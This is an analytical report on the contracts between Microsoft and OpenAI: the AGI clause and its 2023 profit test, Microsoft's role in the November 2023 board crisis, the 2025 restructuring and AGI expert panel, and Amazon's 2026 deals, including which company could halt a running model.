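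In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared the largest of these investments, Nadella warned in an email that the company could end up like IBM, with OpenAI in Microsoft's old role. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power. Explaining his worry at the trial, which GeekWire followed on the court's audio stream, Nadella said Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for its own researchers and one for OpenAI. Microsoft was in effect outsourcing its core AI development, he said, so he wanted access to whatever OpenAI produced and wanted Microsoft's staff to keep learning.

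*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the 2023 terms gave Microsoft the right to place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI over three years. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers there a Microsoft employee. FTC staff had found an exchange of employees in "at least one partnership", which they did not name. The testimony shows that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to such an exchange.

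Under a new test from the same year, OpenAI would reach AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to documents that OpenAI gave investors. The Information, a technology publication, reported the test in December 2024, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reprints a summary.

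According to the court record, Microsoft's 2019 investment entitled it to as much as $20 billion, the 2021 investment to $12 billion and the 2023 investment to $60 billion. These total $92 billion, the same as the target return in the early-2023 planning documents described in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft's claim would therefore account for most of the reported $100 billion threshold. An expert witness for Musk calculated that OpenAI needed $275 billion to pay all its investors in full, so the threshold presumably left out the later investors.

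Microsoft's maximum was also due to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025. Musk's lawyer applied the increase to the whole $92 billion, which would reach about $191 billion after four increases (92 × 1.2⁴). The judge's order applies it only to the $60 billion from the 2023 round, which would bring the total to about $156 billion. The reports don't make clear whether the AGI test followed these sums. If it did, the threshold for AGI under the contract would have risen every January. The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps before they had grown much.

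The reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI wouldn't have needed to earn the money first. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was $2 billion, and a declaration then would have rested on a forecast of what a new system could earn, which Microsoft would have had strong reasons to dispute.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that under the 2023 deal Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology included AGI itself. This conflicts with the CMA's 2025 finding that the licence had an exception for AGI, and with OpenAI's own later descriptions of the deal. Molo may have meant that the profit test had narrowed the exception. Under that test, a system that met the 2019 definition of AGI but couldn't yet earn $100 billion would stay inside the licence, so Microsoft would have access to AGI in the older sense. This is a guess, and the better evidence is that some exception survived.

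Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also reportedly limited Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI by itself. If so, Microsoft was more exposed than the licence alone would suggest, because an AGI declaration could cut it off from OpenAI's best models after it had limited work on its own. How exposed it was would depend largely on whether the limit ended once OpenAI declared AGI, and on what counted as pursuing AGI.

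### The day OpenAI declares AGI

Suppose OpenAI trains a new model on Microsoft's supercomputers, OpenAI's board declares the model to be AGI in 2024, and Microsoft accepts the declaration.

Microsoft would have no right to use the new model or later ones. It couldn't put them into Word or sell access to them on Azure. OpenAI could still choose to license them, on whatever terms it could negotiate.

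Microsoft would probably keep the older models, though accounts of the clause differ. Willison describes all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming void, whereas GeekWire describes a loss of access to future models. GeekWire's reading fits the evidence better. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was licensing "pre-AGI technologies", and GPT-4 would still be one of those after OpenAI had built something stronger. The CMA likewise described AGI as an exception to what the licence covered, not as an event that would end it. Copilot would therefore continue to use GPT-4, running Microsoft's copy on Microsoft's machines.

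In the October 2025 announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said Microsoft's exclusive IP rights and Azure's API exclusivity would last "until" AGI, and presented both as carried over from the existing deal. If the earlier terms worked the same way, OpenAI could have started selling its models through Amazon or Google after an AGI declaration.

If OpenAI had declared that a new model was AGI, ChatGPT would have kept running on Azure. No published account of the contract includes a term that would end the hosting arrangement after such a declaration, and OpenAI could not have moved to another provider at short notice. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that it relied on a single supplier of computing at around that time. The new model would also have been on Azure. Microsoft would have owned the disks that held the model's weights but would have had no licence to run them. The law,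 together with whatever encryption and access controls OpenAI had put in place, would have stopped Microsoft from doing so.

If Microsoft rejected the declaration, what happened next would depend first on who had a usable copy of the model. OpenAI could withhold a model it had never delivered without getting a court order. Microsoft would have to sue for it or use its position as OpenAI's only host to put pressure on the company.

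The clause limited Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology. None of its published or reported terms would have required either company to shut down a server, delete a copy or stop training. Under the clause, OpenAI could have declared AGI and released the model to the public on the same day.

### Safety device or bargaining leverage

The clause was plausibly meant for safety. From the beginning, OpenAI's founders argued about who would control AGI. During negotiations with Musk in 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the lab's leading researcher, told him that one goal of OpenAI was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Altman wrote to Musk in 2022 that the for-profit structure had to raise a great deal of money and still leave a way to "give the AGI to humanity". The clause fits those aims because it kept AGI away from Microsoft, which had duties to its shareholders, and let OpenAI's board,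 which had no such duties, decide when AGI had been reached.

The clause would also have had some practical value in an emergency. If Microsoft had no right to a model and no copy in its own service, OpenAI could withdraw the model from customers on its own. OpenAI did not have that advantage with GPT-3 or GPT-4, which both companies could run.

However, the trigger had little to do with danger. The licence would still have covered a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't do most people's jobs. From 2023 it would also have covered such a model if it couldn't earn $100 billion. The clause also restrained only Microsoft, although OpenAI's founders had considered controls on the lab's own releases. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and a month later he suggested bylaws requiring the board's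 consent before such a release. The published accounts describe nothing similar in the contract with Microsoft.

The case that the clause gave OpenAI leverage rests mostly on how the two companies behaved later. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* summarises a press report that by 2025 Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, that Nadella doubted anyone could reach such a benchmark, and that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Each side's view of the technology suited its commercial position. Both may have been sincere, but the threat of a declaration was useful to OpenAI whether or not anyone intended to make one.

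Microsoft also had leverage, because it had the right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025, OpenAI needed that approval to complete a restructuring on which new investment depended. Both sides made concessions in the October deal, and the AGI clause was one of the terms they negotiated.

The 2023 test is the hardest part of the clause to reconcile with a safety purpose. It delayed the cut-off until the technology could pay back the investors, whereas a test designed for safety would have measured how much harm a system could do, or at least what it could do without human help. The number was arguably easier to enforce than the vague 2019 definition, because both sides could check it. Safety probably explains why OpenAI wanted the clause in 2019, but by 2023 the companies were treating it mainly as a financial term.

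### Five days in November 2023

The clause was only as strong as the OpenAI board's ability to act against Microsoft's wishes. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, a much less drastic step than declaring AGI, but he returned five days later.

On paper Microsoft had little say in the matter. It had no seat on the board, and one of its executives, Michael Wetter, later testified that it had "zero voting rights". It did have an approval right over "Major Decisions" in the for-profit arm. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists these as changes to the arm's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. They needed approval from a majority of the outside investors, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block any of them. The reported list doesn't include dismissing the chief executive or withdrawing a model.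 But if the board had wanted to end OpenAI's work permanently by dissolving the for-profit arm, it would apparently have needed Microsoft's agreement.

The board told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, on the evening of Thursday 16 November. She called Nadella and Scott the next day, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had known nothing beforehand and that a director should have told OpenAI's largest investor. He called the board's conduct "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). He said he had asked the directors for specific reasons and never got a clear answer.

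At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman, who was on a call with the board, and asked him to ring when he had finished, saying "I have one idea." By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

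On Sunday night, with the board still refusing to reinstate Altman, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire him and his senior colleagues. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring the whole team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares of OpenAI they would be giving up. Those promised shares made up most of the value of an OpenAI job, and they would be worth little if the company collapsed.

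Nadella said he had wanted to keep the team from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk, and that the alternative was for OpenAI's staff to scatter. He said hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". That is plausible, since Microsoft had spent years building its products around OpenAI and was unlikely to choose to start again at a cost of $25 billion. But the offer could still have changed the negotiation, even if Nadella hoped nobody would accept it.

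The trial exhibits indexed on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, include the staff's letter threatening to leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission. The board's legal duty was to that mission, so it had to consider how much of OpenAI would be left to carry it out.

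None of this required a contractual right over OpenAI. Any company with enough money could have offered the jobs. Microsoft's offer was stronger than most because it also had the chips on which OpenAI trained its models, and a licence to much of the technology. Engineers who joined Google would have had to leave their work behind, while those who joined Microsoft might have been able to carry on with a good deal of it. (The trial coverage doesn't report that anyone put it to them in those terms.)

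Accounts of the crisis by GeekWire, Courthouse News and Luciano-Adams don't mention a threat to cut off OpenAI's computing. Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that Microsoft had taken control of the lab, and a message threatening to suspend Azure would have helped them a great deal. The absence of such a message from these accounts is fairly good evidence that Microsoft made no such threat in writing, but weaker evidence about phone calls or what the directors feared Microsoft might do.

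### Vetting the new directors

By Tuesday 21 November the argument was about who would replace the directors. Altman texted Nadella to ask whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Scott gave one name a "strong no", followed by "Strong strong no". The names were blacked out in the January 2026 versions of the messages, but Nadella testified that he had opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had once sat on Amazon's board. He said he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

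Musk's lawyers argued that a profit-making company had in effect chosen the board of a charity. Nadella replied that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board had been free to ignore it. Bret Taylor, who became the new chairman, testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones.

The messages partly support both sides. Greene and Gordon didn't join the board that OpenAI announced that night. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, did join in March 2024. But Microsoft didn't get its way over Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, as a company with a real veto could have. Smith called Summers "too risky" because he was unpredictable and would have a large say in Altman's future. Altman replied that he would accept Summers anyway to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft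 could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

The CMA's view that Microsoft was influential without driving events fits the later evidence reasonably well. But the trial record shows that Microsoft was more involved in choosing directors than that phrase suggests, which may have mattered for safety. Musk's lawyers contrasted the departing directors, some of whom knew about AI safety and governance, with Nadella's candidates. Nadella testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he thought OpenAI's problem was the maturity of its board. "I didn't think the challenge was safety", he said. The membership of a later board would matter if it ever had to decide whether to withdraw a profitable model.

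### Whether Microsoft could have continued alone

Musk's lawyers also questioned Nadella about the November 2023 interview in which he said Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. According to The American Bazaar, he said, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability", and described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". The lawyers treated the last phrase as an admission of control.

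Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology. Customers feared losing the models they relied on, and he wanted them to know that Microsoft would keep its rights even if OpenAI fell apart: "It all just doesn't disappear." Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reports that he drew the same distinction for the jury, between broad access to OpenAI's technology and control over its operations.

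The distinction is sound, but "all the IP rights" was probably an exaggeration. If the AGI exception was still in force, as the CMA found, Microsoft's IP rights were limited. The reported limit on Microsoft pursuing AGI by itself would also have made it harder for the company to keep improving the models without OpenAI, unless that limit ended with the partnership.

"All the capability" is doubtful for a different reason. Microsoft had the chips and a copy of GPT-4, so it could have kept serving that model for some time, but building the next one would have required people who knew how. If Microsoft had already employed enough of them, it would have had much less reason to prepare a $25 billion offer for OpenAI's team. The 20 embedded engineers would have helped, but they were a small fraction of the number it was trying to hire. Nadella said he feared that OpenAI's staff would go to a competitor.

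Microsoft's ability to keep serving GPT-4 matters most, though, to the question of who can take a model offline. Suppose the board had concluded on 17 November that GPT-4 was dangerous and decided to withdraw the model instead of dismissing Altman. OpenAI could have closed ChatGPT and its own API within minutes without asking anyone. Microsoft would still have had its own copy, running in Copilot and in the Azure service it sold to businesses. The board would have had to ask Nadella to turn that copy off, in a week when he was promising customers that their service would continue. If he refused, the AGI clause wouldn't have helped, because nobody could plausibly have claimed that GPT-4 could generate $100 billion in profits.

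## Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025: the expert panel and the new licence

In 2025 Microsoft extended the term of its rights to OpenAI's models and gave up much of its control over where OpenAI could run them. The companies amended their contract in January and October, and in between they argued about the AGI clause and OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company.

### From exclusive host to first refusal

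On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others. Azure was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud, so the project depended on Microsoft loosening that term, as GeekWire explained. Microsoft (2025) announced the change the same day in *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI*. The new terms gave Microsoft a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply any new computing capacity and could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft didn't publish how long it had to answer, or whether it had to match a competitor's price.

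Microsoft added that it had "approved" OpenAI building extra capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". The wording suggests that OpenAI still needed permission to build, and that Microsoft expected to keep running most of the services OpenAI's customers used. The other main terms were to continue through 2030: Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into products such as Copilot, each company paid the other a share of some revenue, and OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure. OpenAI also made a large new Azure commitment of undisclosed size.

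At first this did little to protect OpenAI from a cut-off, because new data centres take a long time to build and the API still ran only on Azure. But OpenAI kept adding suppliers, and by June it had a deal to use Google's cloud too, according to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025).

Microsoft may not have minded much. Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that it "didn't make sense" for Microsoft to be "a hoster for one model company". He wanted data centres spread around the world that could serve many customers, and didn't want to fill them all with one generation of chips. One of his interviewers, Dylan Patel, estimated that Microsoft had cut its planned capacity for 2028 from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about nine and a half.

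### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

OpenAI wanted to replace its investors' capped claims on future profits with ordinary shares, which would make it easier to raise money and eventually to list on a stock exchange. Microsoft had to approve the change, and the two companies first had to agree what percentage of the new company Microsoft should get for its capped claim.

OpenAI was also short of time, because it stood to lose as much as $10 billion of investment if it hadn't converted by the end of the year (Field, 2025, *OpenAI has an AGI problem*). Microsoft had no such deadline, because its existing rights ran to 2030. Microsoft threatened to stall, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information and the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft would have kept its share of revenue and its claim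 on future profits, while OpenAI's plans to go public would have failed.

OpenAI wanted Microsoft to exchange its claim on OpenAI's future profits for about 33 percent of the restructured company, and to accept less than the 20 percent of revenue it was receiving. Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and its licence extended beyond 2030. One compromise under discussion would have kept the clause but replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher bar that OpenAI would presumably reach later.

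The same reporting helps explain why Microsoft was so keen to remove the clause. The 2023 profit test, called "Sufficient AGI" in the contract, required Microsoft to approve the method of calculation, so OpenAI's board couldn't declare AGI under that test by itself. But The Decoder describes the test as an addition to the 2019 clause, whereas earlier reports presented it as the only way to declare AGI. If the 2019 definition still applied, the board could have declared AGI on its own judgement, regardless of the profit test.

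They also fought over technology that OpenAI didn't yet own. The 2023 contract gave Microsoft access to whatever OpenAI acquired by buying other companies, and in June 2025 OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up. OpenAI argued that keeping Windsurf's technology from Microsoft would spare both companies trouble with regulators, since Microsoft owned a competing product through GitHub. According to Axios, OpenAI was also considering the "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law. That might have drawn regulators' attention to OpenAI itself.

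An older complaint from Microsoft bears on the licence these talks produced. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, had trouble reproducing OpenAI's models and complained for weeks that the lab wasn't sharing what the contract required. Microsoft's teams reportedly struggled to understand techniques such as "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's methods evidently didn't guarantee that OpenAI would explain them.

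On 11 September the companies signed a non-binding memorandum and disclosed almost none of its contents. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO*, noted that the attorneys general of California and Delaware still had to clear the restructuring. They did so when the final deal came out in October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized".

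### The agreement of 28 October

Everything public about the final contract comes from one announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, which both companies posted (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). It has a short introduction and eleven bullet points. The exhibit that Microsoft (2025) filed with the US securities regulator the next day is a copy of the post. The terms below are therefore the companies' own summary of a contract that nobody outside has been able to check.

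OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Microsoft received about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, which values the company at $500 billion. The percentage counts every investment and employee award that could turn into shares. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent, close to the 33 percent reported in June.

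The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held slightly less, about 26 percent, but kept control of the company. Neither company announced a board seat for Microsoft or explained what had happened to its old right to approve major decisions. The stake gave Microsoft a strong financial reason to care whether OpenAI withdrew a successful product, but nothing published gave it a vote on that decision.

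OpenAI got the structure it needed and the investment that SoftBank and others had made conditional on it. The analyst Zeus Kerravala, quoted in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), thought Microsoft had still done better, because it had given up cloud exclusivity, "something it was struggling to meet anyway", and got long-term access to the technology. His view fits what Nadella said about not wanting to build for one lab, and it fits the summer's bargaining, in which Microsoft was able to wait.

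### What the panel would decide

It would still be up to OpenAI to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. No published term let Microsoft or the panel start the process. Whether OpenAI had reached AGI would matter much less than before, because Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models either way.

| | Before AGI | After the panel verifies AGI |
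|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive licence | Licence through 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Research methods | Rights through 2030 at the latest | No further rights |
| OpenAI's API | Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers | Presumably any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Continues | Ends, though OpenAI may still owe deferred payments |
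| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI | Allowed within limits on computing | Allowed without those limits |

The limits on Microsoft in the last row applied "prior to AGI being declared", whereas the revenue share and the research rights lasted until the panel had verified the declaration. If the contract used the same words, Microsoft would have been free of the limits as soon as OpenAI declared AGI, even if the panel later rejected the declaration. For the two kinds of exclusivity, the companies wrote only "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which could mean the date of the declaration or the date of its verification.

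OpenAI would have gained a good deal from a successful declaration. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* reported that Microsoft was still entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Verification would have ended that share and let OpenAI sell its API through Amazon or Google, which is presumably why Microsoft wanted someone other than OpenAI to check the declaration.

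Neither company disclosed who would choose the experts, how many there would be, how long they would have, whether they had to be unanimous, or whether OpenAI could try again after a refusal. OpenAI declined to give Field any details. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticised the arrangement because the companies with the most at stake were "the ones making the call". That may be too harsh, since a panel that Microsoft and OpenAI appointed jointly could still be fairly independent of each of them, but outsiders can't tell without the selection rules.

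The standard for AGI was also secret. A joint statement of February 2026, quoted by Willison, describes "the contractual definition of AGI" as unchanged, so the contract did contain one. It could have been the 2019 definition, the 2023 profit test, or something new. The choice would affect which experts the panel needed, since AI researchers and labour economists are suited to comparing a model with human workers, while judging whether a system could earn $100 billion is closer to valuing a company.

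Both chief executives had stopped treating AGI as a useful threshold. Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" on the day the deal came out. Nadella had said that for the industry to award itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and he reportedly thought the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10 percent a year. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If that is right, a panel asked to rule on whether AGI had been reached would have had to draw a line that OpenAI didn't believe existed.

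### Research IP

Microsoft's licence gave it rights to models and products through 2032. Its rights to research, which the companies defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

For most models, research IP excluded the weights, the architecture (the design of the network), the inference code that serves the model, the fine-tuning code that adapts it to particular tasks, and the technology of OpenAI's data centres. The companies wrote that Microsoft "retains" its rights to all of these. Those rights presumably last through 2032, since the companies gave no other date. The methods that did count as research IP would be things like a recipe for filtering training text, or a way of rewarding a model for good reasoning. Microsoft would need them to train better models, but not to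 run the existing ones.

Nadella interpreted the hardware part broadly. When the Dwarkesh Podcast interviewers asked how much of OpenAI's chip design programme Microsoft could see, he said "All of it." Only OpenAI's consumer devices were excluded. Microsoft intended to build OpenAI's designs for OpenAI first and then extend them for its own use. It might therefore run its copies of the models on chips that OpenAI had designed for them.

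Models "intended for internal deployment or research only" had a rule of their own. The companies gave them as an example of research IP, and then began the list of things that research IP does not include with the words "Beyond that". The natural reading is that the weights of an internal-only model counted as research IP, with the earlier end date, and that the weights of every other model did not. (The two companies' versions of this sentence differ by one comma, which doesn't settle anything.)

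Journalists disagreed about whether Microsoft could get OpenAI's internal models. Field concluded that Microsoft could get access even to models that OpenAI meant only for itself, while Nolan concluded that it would not have the weights or core design details of any model considered "research". Field's reading fits the published wording better, though the contract itself could have said something narrower. The companies wrote that Microsoft retained its rights to weights, among other things, without limiting those rights to released models, and they expressly listed internal models among the research to which Microsoft had rights. Nolan's reading would hold if weights were never research IP and the rights through 2032 covered only released models, because neither set of rights would then cover an internal model's weights.

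Suppose the October terms had stayed in force, OpenAI had released a model in ChatGPT and its API in early 2026, and the panel verified AGI in mid-2028. Microsoft could run the model in Copilot and on Azure, and fine-tune it, until the end of 2032. From mid-2028 it would no longer have any right to the confidential methods OpenAI used to train the model. Its engineers would still remember what they had learned, and the companies didn't publish any rule about that. If OpenAI decided in 2029 that the model was dangerous, it could close its own services, but Microsoft's licence would have three or four more years to run.

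Suppose instead that in 2027 OpenAI trains a stronger model to help its own researchers and never intends to sell it. This model is research IP. On Field's reading, Microsoft has rights to it, including the weights, until the panel verifies AGI in mid-2028, perhaps on the basis of this model. Without verification, those rights would end after 2030. OpenAI could shut the model down on its own as long as it hadn't given Microsoft a copy, and no published term required it to provide one by a particular date. Suleyman's complaints suggest that OpenAI might have been slow to do so.

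If OpenAI changed its mind and released the model in 2029, the model would presumably fall under the part of the licence that ran through 2032. Microsoft would regain access, this time with "safety guardrails", because the model would be post-AGI. The rule may have given OpenAI a reason to keep its best systems in-house. It also depended on what OpenAI intended, which makes it hard to apply to a model that staff use for six months before the company decides whether to launch it.

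### Where OpenAI could run its products

The October agreement ended the right of first refusal that Microsoft had gained in January, so OpenAI could buy computing from anyone without asking Microsoft first. Microsoft had already given up exclusivity over new capacity in January, and it still had exclusivity over the API after October. Fortune's description of the October change as Microsoft giving up its cloud exclusivity was therefore not strictly accurate.

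Nadella said ChatGPT is finished software and OpenAI "can run it anywhere". He said the API, a building block for other companies' software, had to stay on Azure. API products that OpenAI developed jointly with another company also had to run on Azure, while other joint products could run on any cloud.

The boundary between API and non-API products was unclear. Nadella referred to a "stateless" API, which stores nothing between requests, so a customer's program has to resend the whole conversation each time. His interviewers asked what would happen if OpenAI and the software company Salesforce trained a model together and deployed it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella answered that any custom agreement of that kind would have to run on Azure, with a few exceptions such as the US government. But Salesforce might well have called the result a non-API product, which the published terms allowed to run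 anywhere. Microsoft and OpenAI never published a definition that would settle the question.

If Microsoft had cut off Azure, the distinction between ChatGPT and the API would have mattered more than the size of Microsoft's stake. ChatGPT could have kept running with less capacity if OpenAI had moved enough of it to Oracle or Google. The contract allowed the API to run only on Azure, except for national security customers. In an emergency, OpenAI could have started the API on another cloud if it had the machines ready, but that would have breached the contract.

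OpenAI also agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. The companies did not disclose the period, any yearly minimum, any penalty for buying less, or what would happen if Microsoft failed to deliver. A commitment that large meant a good part of OpenAI's work would stay for years on Microsoft's machines, where Microsoft could physically stop it. It also gave Microsoft a strong financial reason not to stop that work.

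The new agreement let Microsoft develop AGI alone or with other companies. The old contract had barred it from developing AGI by itself until 2030, The Wall Street Journal had reported. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, but models built that way had to stay under a computing limit until OpenAI declared AGI. The companies didn't publish the limit, but described it as "significantly larger" than the systems that trained the leading models of the day, so it probably wouldn't have constrained Microsoft for some time.

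Under the agreement, OpenAI could now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. These criteria were also unpublished. Once people have downloaded such a model, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft can take those copies offline.

### Whether either side could halt a running model

None of the eleven published points gave either company a right to stop a model the other was running. The points left open whether OpenAI could order Microsoft to take down a copy of an OpenAI model, and whether Microsoft could suspend the computers OpenAI rented.

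The "appropriate safety guardrails" came closest to a right to stop a model. They might have included a right for OpenAI to recall a dangerous model, or a duty on Microsoft to test models before offering them to customers and to filter requests. They might also have been little more than a promise to agree on something later. The companies never explained who would decide what was appropriate. In the companies' wording, the guardrails applied to models made after AGI, so even strong ones might not have covered a dangerous model made earlier.

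The concessions that Bonta obtained from OpenAI don't obviously fill the gap. They could help ensure that OpenAI's directors took a safety warning seriously, but Microsoft's copy would still be on Microsoft's servers, under a licence that the attorneys general had not publicly made conditional on anything.

The rules for ending the contract are also missing. OpenAI warned investors in early 2026 that it could suffer if Microsoft "modifies or terminates" the partnership, according to a CNBC report relayed by Reuters. The warning is weak evidence that Microsoft could end the contract, because OpenAI called it a standard legal risk factor and companies often warn about events that their contracts make unlikely. More of the terms may become public if OpenAI lists its shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing, and US companies generally have to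 disclose their most important contracts before they sell shares to the public, though they can redact parts of them.

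## Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon in 2026: the end of the AGI clause

Six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, OpenAI announced a large purchase of computing from Amazon. By summer 2026, Amazon had also invested in OpenAI and was running OpenAI's models for its own customers. Offering the models to Amazon's customers conflicted, or nearly conflicted, with Microsoft's remaining exclusivity. The companies resolved this in April 2026 by ending the exclusivity, and they removed most or all of the AGI clause at the same time.

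### Amazon becomes a host and an investor

On 3 November 2025, OpenAI committed to spend $38 billion with AWS over seven years (OpenAI, 2025). The money would pay for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, which OpenAI could use to serve ChatGPT or train new models. OpenAI started using AWS machines immediately, and AWS aimed to have all the capacity running by the end of 2026.

Under this agreement, OpenAI simply rented Amazon's computers to run its own services. The companies did not announce any right for Amazon to sell OpenAI's frontier models. Amazon already offered OpenAI's open-weight models on Bedrock, but anyone could download those.

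The deal of 27 February 2026 went much further. OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, and that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing AWS agreement. OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. (A large nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt.)

AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to run teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). The two companies would jointly build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents on Bedrock. OpenAI would also help develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products, which Amazon's teams could adapt further. The announcement did not specify whose machines would run the customised models or whether Amazon would hold their weights.

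More is known about the investment than about the cloud contract, because Amazon had to file papers with the US securities regulator. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* describes them. Amazon owed $15 billion by 31 March and could invest the other $35 billion at any time until the end of 2028. It would have to invest if OpenAI listed on a stock market or if there was a "Mandatory Funding Event". The definition of that event is redacted, but Amazon would have to provide the money within five business days of it.

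The hidden event may have been AGI. Two days before the deal, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the $35 billion would depend on either an IPO or an AGI milestone, though the terms were still being negotiated. Altman seemed to deny this when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Both accounts could be true, because a payment could fall due at AGI without the deal ending there.

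Amazon completed its full $50 billion investment by the end of July, for a stake of about 5 percent, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. A listing can't have forced the payment, because the filed terms set the payment deadline for a listing no earlier than five business days after OpenAI published a prospectus, and OpenAI hadn't published one. Either Amazon chose to pay early, OpenAI had reached the undisclosed milestone, or the companies had changed the terms.

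Until Amazon paid, the investment also gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep the partnership going. As GeekWire noted, Amazon's obligation to invest the $35 billion would have ended if a separate Joint Collaboration Agreement ended. Neither that agreement nor the cloud services contract is public, so outsiders can't tell how either company could end them or whether Amazon may suspend OpenAI's computing. Under the terms in the filings, each side can ask a court to enforce the share purchase, but that right doesn't cover OpenAI's access to computing.

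### Stateless and stateful

When OpenAI and Amazon announced their deal, Microsoft still had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's API could run only on Azure. Microsoft and OpenAI therefore issued a joint statement the same day (OpenAI, 2026). They wrote that the new deals changed none of the October terms and that those terms had always allowed for collaborations like the one with Amazon. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, and OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, would stay on Azure.

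So Amazon could sell Frontier but not host it, though it could host the new runtime because the runtime was stateful. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains how a stateful runtime differs from a stateless API. If an agent handles refunds for a shop through a stateless API, the shop's own software has to store the customer's complaint, look up the order, and resend the whole history to the model at every step. If a manager needs a day to approve the refund, the shop's software must also save the agent's progress. A stateful runtime does all of this inside the shop's AWS account.

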